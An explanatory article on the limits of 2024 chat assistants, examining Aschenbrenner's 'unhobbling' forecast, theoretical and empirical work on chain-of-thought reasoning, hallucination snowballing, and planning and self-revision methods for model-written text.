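# The limits of chat assistants: memory, computer use, deliberation and long tasks

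## What could chat assistants not do in 2024, and why?

A chat assistant is a program that answers written requests. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to continue almost any passage plausibly. By early 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all worked in much the same way. The user typed a message, the model wrote a reply, and nothing more happened until the user typed again. The best of these systems did well in school and university exams and wrote usable code, but they could not retain information about a user from one week to the next, operate ordinary office software, or work on a report for three days on their own.

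In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, listed such gaps and argued that most would be fairly easy to close. Developers have since closed some of them, at least in part, so the list is partly out of date and readers can check his prediction. Following a 2024 model through a single reply helps show where the gaps came from.

### How a 2024 model wrote a reply

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that means "stop".

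A model's calculations depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) divides training into two phases. In the first, the developer spends months running terabytes of text through the model, which learns patterns in how words follow one another. The second teaches it to reply well in conversation. After that, the weights normally stay the same, sometimes for years. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who said that the company then ran Claude on tens of thousands of identical servers, which all loaded the same unchanging file.

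Nothing a user types alters the model. It can still hold a conversation because it rereads the whole exchange at each turn. When the user sends a fifth message, the software gives the model the first four messages, its four replies and the new message as one text to continue. For this reason, OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* recommends adding earlier responses to each new request. Programmers call such a system stateless, and the University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information* warns students that every call to a model is an independent event. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a chat and later asks for a cake recipe, the model can leave out the almonds because the allergy is still in the text. If the user asks again in a new chat, the allergy is missing because the text starts empty.

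The text also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's model specifications, the original GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had 128,000 tokens, the length of a substantial novel. Once a conversation outgrew the window, the model could no longer read the beginning. GPT-4 Turbo could write much less than it could read, at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, in one reply.

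### Aschenbrenner's list

Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of the series *Situational Awareness*, which forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027, lists five ways in which models were still "hobbled". They had no long-term memory. They could not use a computer, apart from a few limited tools. They mostly did not think before they answered, so asking ChatGPT for an essay was like asking a person to hand in their first stream of consciousness. They could mostly manage only short exchanges, whereas a colleague might spend a week trying several approaches, consulting other people and writing a long report. They were also not personalised, so a company got a generic chatbot with a short prompt and none of the background its own staff had.

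Assistants lacked memory and personalisation for the same reason. Every user shared one set of fixed weights, and every chat began with an empty transcript, so only the text in the context window could make one firm's assistant different from another's. OpenAI had recently added a memory feature to ChatGPT, but it didn't change the model's weights. As Willison explained, it saved short notes and inserted them as hidden text in later chats.

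A model outputs only tokens, so to use a computer it needs another program to turn its text into actions and turn the results back into something it can read. ChatGPT had such programs for browsing the web and running code, but none that gave it the screen, mouse and keyboard that office workers use.

Chat assistants answered without thinking first because a model writes its reply token by token. Unless somebody asked for intermediate steps, the first token of the reply was also the first token of the answer, and the software never revised it. Asking for steps helped, and users had done so since early 2022. According to *AI in 2025*, models trained extensively to reason before answering reached the public only in September 2024, three months after the essay.

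Chat assistants struggled with long tasks in 2024 partly because they stopped working after each reply until the user wrote again. They had also been trained mostly on short replies. Developers fine-tune a chat model on sample requests paired with good answers, and *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) reports that answers of more than 2,000 words make up 0.1% of such data. Providers also capped the length of replies, often at 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and researchers paid far more attention to long inputs than to long outputs, according to *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (2025).

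One experiment shows how much of this depended on the training examples. *LongWriter* (2024) started from models that could read more than 100,000 tokens but struggled to write at anything like that length. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, to produce long texts by splitting each writing job into smaller ones. After 6,000 of these texts were added to the fine-tuning data, the retrained models wrote well-structured texts of over 10,000 words in one go. That is a very small addition to a model's expensive training. The result supports Aschenbrenner's general view only modestly, because a long essay demands much less than a week's work, which can involve running a test, noticing that it failed and starting again from a different idea.

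### Three remedies and a forecast

Aschenbrenner used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, often at a fraction of the cost of the original training. He proposed three such changes for the years up to 2027.

One approach was to treat a model like a new employee. The essay compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit five minutes into the first day, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. A very long context window might hold all that material. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of over a million tokens, had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its window. But according to a footnote in the essay, nobody had a way to move what a model learns in its window into its weights, as people do when practice turns a lesson into a lasting skill.

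Aschenbrenner thought the most straightforward remedy was to give assistants full access to a computer. He expected models that take in images as well as text to soon join video calls, send email and work in the same applications as people.

The boldest proposal concerned inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. Aschenbrenner judged that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, and asked what would happen if a model could use millions. To convert tokens into human working time, the essay assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so a week of work equals about 240,000 tokens.

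| Tokens of reasoning | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Working time at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes (ChatGPT in 2024) | 1 to 10 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 1 hour 40 minutes to 2 days |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 2 days to 4 weeks |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 weeks to 10 months |

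The table's rows are correct, except that the last one starts slightly too low, since one million tokens is about one month of thought and "multiple months" needs two million or more. By the same arithmetic, the products of the time were far from the bottom of the table. GPT-4 Turbo's longest reply was equivalent to about 41 minutes of thought. Its whole context window would have held just over half a working week, and two months of reasoning would have filled it more than fifteen times.

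The rate of 100 tokens a minute is a much rougher estimate. It treats thinking as an inner monologue, but much skilled work consists of looking at things, handling them or waiting for a result. The table also measures tokens rather than progress. A person who has spent a week on a problem has usually discarded several bad ideas. A model that writes 240,000 tokens may have done the same, or it may have kept repeating the same ideas. Aschenbrenner conceded that the models of 2024 went off track or got stuck after a while.

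If all three remedies worked, Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to be replaced by 2027 with agents more like coworkers. A company would take on an agent as it would a remote employee, and the agent would message colleagues and complete large projects alone over several weeks. He thought this might require base models only somewhat better than GPT-4. His forecast had wide margins of error, and he allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots.

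### How much training is thinking time worth?

Aschenbrenner used results from a board game to estimate the gain from longer reasoning. Jones (2021) had trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more inference compute. Jones found that a small network with a large tree could play as well as a bigger network with a small one. Roughly 16 times as much compute during play (about 1.2 orders of magnitude) made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute.

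Aschenbrenner applied this rate to language models. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of four orders of magnitude. Four divided by 1.2 is 3.3, which he rounded down to three. By this estimate, ten thousand times more thinking would be worth about a thousand times more training, which is very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The calculation assumes that the rate for Hex also holds for language, and that it stays the same over a wider range than Jones measured. The search trees ran only from 1 to 512 positions, less than three orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that a language model can make use of the extra tokens. A Hex program can easily use extra computation because the programmer supplies the search procedure and the rules determine who has won, but a model writing a report has to find its own mistakes.

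Villalobos and Atkinson had already published evidence against a constant rate in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI. They repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the exchange covered only about 1.6 orders of magnitude and disappeared as the program approached perfect play. For most language tasks, they expected one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference to save about one of training. Tasks that involve sequential reasoning, or that break down into easier parts, might allow savings of about two. They had seen savings of three or more orders of magnitude of training, the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind, only in coding problems and formal mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt with little computation and the system can make many attempts.

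Later estimates of the rate itself are more favourable to the essay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied language models directly. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more inference would still replace nearly three of training. But the paper also finds that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, in every period of model releases it covers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range of 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of training for each one of inference, but it takes this from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds no independent support. The essay's exchange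 rate was therefore a fair guess, but it is doubtful that the rate holds over four orders of magnitude for every kind of work.

### Was the ability already there?

The list, the table and the Hex calculation all rest on the claim that GPT-4 "already has most of the raw capabilities" for long and difficult work and needed only a few extra skills to put them together. Aschenbrenner had some evidence for this from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had tried several versions of GPT-4 on a set of tasks for agents, which act through tools in a loop and read each result before choosing the next step. The base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI first released, after training for conversation, completed 20%, and better fine-tuning, tools and surrounding software later raised the figure to nearly 40%. All of these systems were built on the same base model.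 But part of the gain came from further training, and it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether such training uncovers an ability or creates one.

Critics doubted that chat assistants had much hidden ability to uncover. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that language models matched patterns and could not reason, and that neither tools nor extra steps would fix this. A model with internet access still has to judge when to search and which source to trust, and written reasoning helps only if the model picks the right sub-questions and answers each of them correctly. An AI researcher that made up even a small share of its findings would base later work on them. The article cites GPT-4's arithmetic, which never exceeded 10% accuracy once the numbers reached five digits, and ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and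 people averaged 84%.

Compounding errors are a serious worry for any system that works alone for days. But the test scores are less conclusive than Kannegieter thought. Aschenbrenner's account also predicts that the models would fail, since most people would do badly at five-digit multiplication too if they had to answer immediately. To distinguish between the two views, one has to let the same models work through the problems before answering and see what changes.

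Other readers in 2024 thought the gap between a chatbot and an agent would be hard to close, even if models could reason. Long context windows had already arrived without turning coding assistants into colleagues. A model can easily write a million tokens, but keeping it on course for that long is difficult. The essay offers little on how to do this beyond suggesting that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach a model to plan, search and correct itself. A footnote acknowledges that this would take "a new kind of training", since the internet holds hardly any complete records of someone's reasoning through a month-long project.

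On that point Aschenbrenner and the doubters agreed more than they seemed to. Both expected that models would need a kind of training they had not yet had, but they disagreed about how much. If a modest amount could turn an existing chat model into an agent that works reliably for days, "unhobbling" would be a fair name for the change. If developers had to spend as much on it as on the original training, or had to teach each kind of work separately, then the ability was not already latent in the model.

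## Why does an answer written straight out do worse than one worked through?

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) compared the two ways of answering on school word problems, two years before Aschenbrenner's essay. The models were first shown a few solved examples, which either gave only the answers or also spelled out the intermediate steps, and they imitated the pattern they saw. On GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM. The weights were the same in both conditions, so Aschenbrenner was right that, on these problems, some ability had gone unused. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

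Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Its score did not change, so extra tokens alone do not help. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, which did not help either. The reasoning steps need content because a model can do only so much computation per token, and they need to come before the answer because the model cannot take back what it has written.

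### A fixed number of layers for every token

GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are all transformers, which are neural networks made of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and a small network then reworks the result. After the final layer, the last token's list determines the probabilities of the next token. Developers fix the number of layers before training, and every token passes through each layer once, whether it is the word "the" or the answer to a hard sum.

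A longer question contains more tokens, so the model does more computation in total, but it does the extra work in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer reads only what the layer below has produced. In a single pass, a chain of results that each depend on the one before can therefore have no more steps than the model has layers. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass needed every layer to reach.

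Suppose five people, A to E, sit in seats 1 to 5 and change places six times. The task is to name who ends up in seat 4.

| Seats that swap | Seats 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 3 and 4 | D A B E C |

A model that writes out the right-hand column can easily produce each new row in a single pass, because it needs only the previous row and one swap. It can then copy the answer, E, from the last row. A model that answers straight out sees only the left-hand column and has to combine all six swaps within its layers. A written solution can grow longer to handle more swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

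In multiplication, the order of the digits is a further difficulty. Someone working out 347 × 286 on paper adds 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, finding the digits of 99,242 from right to left. A model that answers straight out has to write the left-hand digits first, though they depend on carries from columns it has not yet written.

### What written steps add in theory

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this argument precise. Five classes matter here, and each contains the one above it. In the first three rows, the number of gates in a circuit may grow as a fixed power of the input length n.

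| Class | Problems that the following can solve |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of constant depth made of AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits of gates with at most two inputs, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows with the logarithm of n |
| P | A computer whose running time grows as a fixed power of n |

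The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output, and it corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it may write. With no steps, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. With about log n steps, it can solve only problems in L, and a later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), puts that limit lower, at TC⁰. Once the number of steps is proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input symbol by symbol and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The seat puzzle describes such a machine, with the 120 possible arrangements as its states. With polynomially many steps, transformers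 can solve exactly the problems in P.

These results follow from a general relation. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that a transformer solves with t written tokens. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

The left half holds because a transformer can use each token to record one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer works out what the machine reads next by adding up the past movements to get the machine's position, then finding the last time it was there. The squares on the right reflect the computation attention requires, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

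A few months earlier, Feng and colleagues (2023) had proved a narrower result about arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve these problems directly at every input length unless its size grows faster than any power of that length. If it writes out the derivation, a transformer of constant size can solve them. In their experiments, models failed to learn to give the answers directly but did learn to write out the solutions.

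The upper limit for answers written straight out depends little on engineering details. Chiang, in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extends it to models that calculate with far more digits than real ones do. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) finds a similar limit for transformers that encode word order by rotation, as many current models do. The proofs that transformers can do more by working through a problem rely on more assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

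The theorems also don't explain every failure. Kannegieter's example was GPT-4's poor five-digit multiplication, but multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so a shallow network could in principle do it in one pass. The cause must lie in what the model had learned, or in practical matters such as number formats. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) points out that models read numbers in chunks of up to three digits, and do markedly worse at mathematics when engineers round their internal numbers to save memory.

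### Have the assumptions survived 2026?

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even that it is smaller than P. The claim that a transformer cannot solve the seat puzzle straight out at every length holds only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The corresponding claim for linear equations needs only the weaker assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed TC⁰ ≠ P as open in August 2026, which means TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was open too.

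That autumn AI systems produced new results on several famous questions in the same field. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation, found by one of their models, of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems require something close to trying every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports the reactions of the two researchers who proposed it. In November the two companies published computer-checkable proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The transformer theorems do not depend on either statement. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two complexity theorists found, in an OpenAI paper, a new lower bound on the number of gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates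 in a list. This problem lies inside TC⁰, because a shallow circuit can compare every pair of items at once, so the bound cannot separate TC⁰ from any larger class.

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is still widely believed but unproven. That belief is a little less reassuring than it was a year ago, because much research had also relied on the exponential time hypothesis.

Some limits can be proved without relying on unproven conjectures. If a model stores each number in a fixed number of bits however long its input is, its straight-out answers fall within AC⁰, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot even take a majority vote. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives unconditional limits for such models even when they may write a logarithmic number of steps. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, but the theorems concern inputs that grow without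 bound, and real context windows are finite.

### Do trained models run into the limit?

He and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the seat puzzle. Each move is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the model has to name the combined result, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every move were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the experimenters replaced these notes with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

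Other small models learned to answer without notes, but they could follow only up to about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Each layer evidently handles more than one move, presumably because it can combine neighbouring moves in parallel.

The theory fits less well with the finding that models did no better than guessing when they wrote down only some of the running results. A four-layer network can combine far more than two moves in one pass, so the architecture allows a solution that the models did not learn in training.

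The same distinction matters for the tests on full-sized models. He and colleagues described the puzzle in words, as rotations of an object, to several versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When it could reason in writing, the largest version, with 32 billion weights, scored 62% on four moves and 29% on eight. Without written reasoning, no version exceeded 3%. He and colleagues interpret this as the predicted fall to the baseline. But a large network should have enough depth for four moves, and the models did just as badly on versions of the puzzle that a shallow circuit can solve. The experiment shows that these models need written steps, but it doesn't show that limited depth is the reason.

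Scores in mathematics also fell sharply. Four open reasoning models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when filler replaced their reasoning. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 69 on the 2025 one. These figures probably somewhat exaggerate the disadvantage of answering straight out, since the models had learned to reason first and the experimenters then forced them to answer without reasoning.

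The information a model takes from its finished reasoning can be quite simple. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning entirely. By that stage a sentence usually states the answer, and the model only has to find it when producing its final response.

### Early words that a model cannot take back

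The software never revises a token once the model has produced it, so everything the model writes afterwards has to continue from it. If a reply begins with "No", the most plausible continuation is an explanation of why the answer is no, even if that answer is wrong.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the effect with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, the second whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 one-way flights connected two cities. The right answer was always yes in the first set and no in the other two, so a model that got a question wrong would have to support its answer with a false claim that the researchers could check.

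GPT-4 began with yes or no on 96% of the questions and ChatGPT on 98%, but GPT-4 was right only 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. Both then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers put such claims to the same model in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%, so each model could usually recognize that the support it had made up was false.

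The very low scores need a second explanation, because random guessing would have got half the questions right. GPT-4 must have leaned towards the wrong answer. For the primes, a habit of saying no could explain both the error and its later correction, since the right reply to the follow-up question ("Is 10733 divisible by 3?") was also no. That habit cannot explain the errors on the questions about senators and flights, where the model first said yes.

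Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. They made no errors on the senator questions, and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Working in steps addresses both causes because it gives the model more passes before it commits to a verdict. But a mistake in an early step can have the same effect as a wrong first word. In one case, ChatGPT invented a third flight out of a city that had only two. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

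*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains such errors by association, where a false statement in the text strengthens the model's link to the wrong continuation. Zhang and colleagues tested choosing less probable tokens, which did not help. They suggested training models on examples that give a wrong solution, retract it, and then give the right one. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, now write such corrections themselves.

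### Where written reasoning fails to help

If written steps help by supplying missing depth, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, even though written reasoning had the advantage of more computation.

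Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Written steps brought little or no gain on common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding. On MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and a model that wrote the plan and handed it to a conventional solver did better still. The models tested reasoned because a prompt told them to, so these results may understate the gain for models trained to reason.

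Written reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among tasks that psychologists had found people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not fall. On a subset of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, barely above chance, while GPT-4o's direct answers reached 94%. This compares two different models because the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

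Reasoning also made all six vision models tested worse at recognising faces. On a task where models had to learn labels with exceptions to a simple rule, reasoning increased the rounds of practice they needed by up to 331%. In these cases the useful information is a statistical pattern, a visual detail or a plain list of exceptions, and putting it into words replaces it with a tidier but incorrect rule.

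More recent work has found that too much reasoning can also do harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Models can write tens or hundreds of times more than necessary on trivial problems. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues traced the decline to errors that build up step by step, and found that the best length gets shorter as models get more capable. A correlation between length and failure doesn't show that length causes failure, since hard problems produce both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers better evidence from questions about what other people believe or intend. Long reasoning went with failure there too, but limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem.

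A model that can use tools may reason through a task instead of using them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, when without reasoning it would have run the code. In another case, the model reasoned that it couldn't access an online document, so it never searched for it.

### How good are straight-out answers now?

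Straight-out answers have improved, but unevenly. In He and colleagues' tests, models could solve 13% to 33% of MATH-500 problems without their reasoning, and the largest model did best. The share that depended on reasoning hardly varied with size, because as bigger models solved more problems in one pass, roughly as many others became solvable only with written steps. These were open models from 2025 with at most 32 billion weights, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

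On common-sense questions, the gap is much smaller and can be reversed. *BrainBench* (2026), which tested models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led to a wrong one.

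The difference is hard to measure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that some models keep reasoning when told to answer directly, so a good score under that instruction may still depend partly on written steps. For some jobs, though, developers now leave reasoning out on purpose. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a transformer that returns probabilities for all the possible answers after a single pass. TypeSafe AI designed it for work such as sorting messages and extracting facts. He and colleagues expect one pass to be enough for tasks of this kind. If they are right, written reasoning would add expense without improving the answers.

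### Is it like fast and slow thinking in people?

Aschenbrenner's comparison with a first stream of consciousness recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and language models the same set of new word analogies. Misleading similarities in meaning made both do worse, and pushed the people to work step by step.

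The comparison with a person answering quickly is weaker for puzzles designed to catch out fast thinkers. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that written reasoning helped ChatGPT models with such puzzles, though they solved most of them even when told to give the shortest possible answer. The models may have learned to give the right answer as their first response.

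Deliberation is also not quite the same in models as in people. Liu and colleagues studied six tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse, and it consistently made models do worse on only three of them. When people explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true, they become worse at spotting the contradiction, whereas models generally improved, probably because they had seen a lot of formal logic in training. Writing out steps also doesn't guarantee that a model will reconsider its first answer. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes evidence that models tend to reason towards biases they already have and seldom explore alternatives.

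The largest difference is that a person can think for as long as they like before speaking, in pictures as well as sentences, while an ordinary transformer can extend its thinking only by writing. Some experimental designs come closer to silent thought by feeding a list of numbers back into the network in place of a token, or by running the same layers several times. Work by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of such rounds has the same limit as a single pass, so for problems like the seat puzzle, the number of rounds would have to grow with the number of moves.

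## Do essays and reports improve when a model plans, drafts and revises?

Aschenbrenner's comparison of a chatbot's essay with a first stream of consciousness assumes that good writing takes more than one pass. Research on human writers supports this. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a theory of writing that drew on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. It describes three basic processes: planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing. Thomson (2026) explains in *the process of writing* that writers move between these processes rather than completing them in order. A writer may change the plan in the middle of a sentence, or reject a phrase before writing it down. Hayes later removed planning and reviewing from his model as separate processes in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, so the division into three is open to dispute, though Thomson still finds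 the original observations apt.

A model that writes an essay in one pass has no written plan to revise, writes the introduction before the conclusion exists, and cannot delete a weak paragraph. Software can make up for these limits by calling the model several times. An early call can produce an outline, which gives the model a plan in its context window. A later call can include the finished draft, so that the model reads the whole text before writing a new version and can leave out weak paragraphs.

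### Writing from an outline

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, built a system called STORM that needs only a topic. It does most of its work before the first sentence of the article:

1. STORM finds Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to choose five perspectives on the subject, plus one that covers the basic facts.
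2. For each perspective, the model plays both a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web searches, for up to five rounds.
3. The model drafts an outline from what it already knows and improves it with the help of these conversations.
4. It writes each section separately, using the sources that best match the section's headings.
5. It removes repetition from the combined text and adds a summary at the top.

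Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared articles by STORM and a simpler system on 20 topics, and two editors judged each pair. They rated the organisation of STORM's articles as good 70% of the time, compared with 45% for the other system, and preferred STORM in 26 of the 40 comparisons. STORM also scored higher on coverage and interest, but those differences could be due to chance.

The simpler system also wrote from an outline, so the editors' verdict mainly supports STORM's way of doing research. To test outlining itself, Shao and colleagues removed that stage and scored the articles automatically. Without an outline, the articles mentioned about half as many of the people, places and other names found in the human-written versions, and their relevance score fell from 4.45 to 3.35 out of 5. Their organisation score rose very slightly, even though an outline should help organisation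 most.

One explanation is that an outline divides up the work. Without one, the model had to write the whole article at once instead of section by section from matching sources. A basic search system improved similarly when it ran a new search for each section title and wrote the sections separately. Its coverage of the names in the human-written articles rose from 7.6% to 12.6%.

The editors found STORM's articles less informative than real Wikipedia pages. Seven of the ten said the articles sounded emotional or biased, a tone that came from web sources. Some articles also connected unrelated facts. STORM does little to catch these faults, because its only revision is to remove repetition. All ten editors still thought STORM would help them prepare an article.

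### Criticising and rewriting

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the context window so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. In one example, a user says they would like to play table tennis, and the model replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then comments that this reply contains no information about table tennis. Its new version mentions quick reflexes and asks whether the user has played before.

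GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. Revision also made GPT-4 much better at inventing acronyms, but raised its mathematics score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. People who did not know which version was which judged some of the writing tasks, and GPT-4 served as a second judge.

The gains depended on how specific the comments were. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with general ones and 0 with none. In mathematics, its comments were rarely specific, and for 94% of the solutions the comment was that everything looked good.

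None of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues tested involved writing an essay or a report. Adding a missing detail to a two-line reply is much easier than noticing that the third section of a report contradicts the first.

### When a model makes its own work worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on an answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right, which kept it from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's score on school word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, two rounds of review lowered its score to 89.0%.

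One of Huang and colleagues' experiments reused a task from *Self-Refine* in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original instructions did not make clear that every word had to appear, and only the later request for feedback included this requirement. Huang and colleagues moved it into the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then included 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, more than the 67.0% that *Self-Refine* had reported after revision. When the model revised this better draft, coverage fell to 75.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of revision had therefore come from explaining the task properly. The test measured only word coverage, however, so the revised texts could still have read better.

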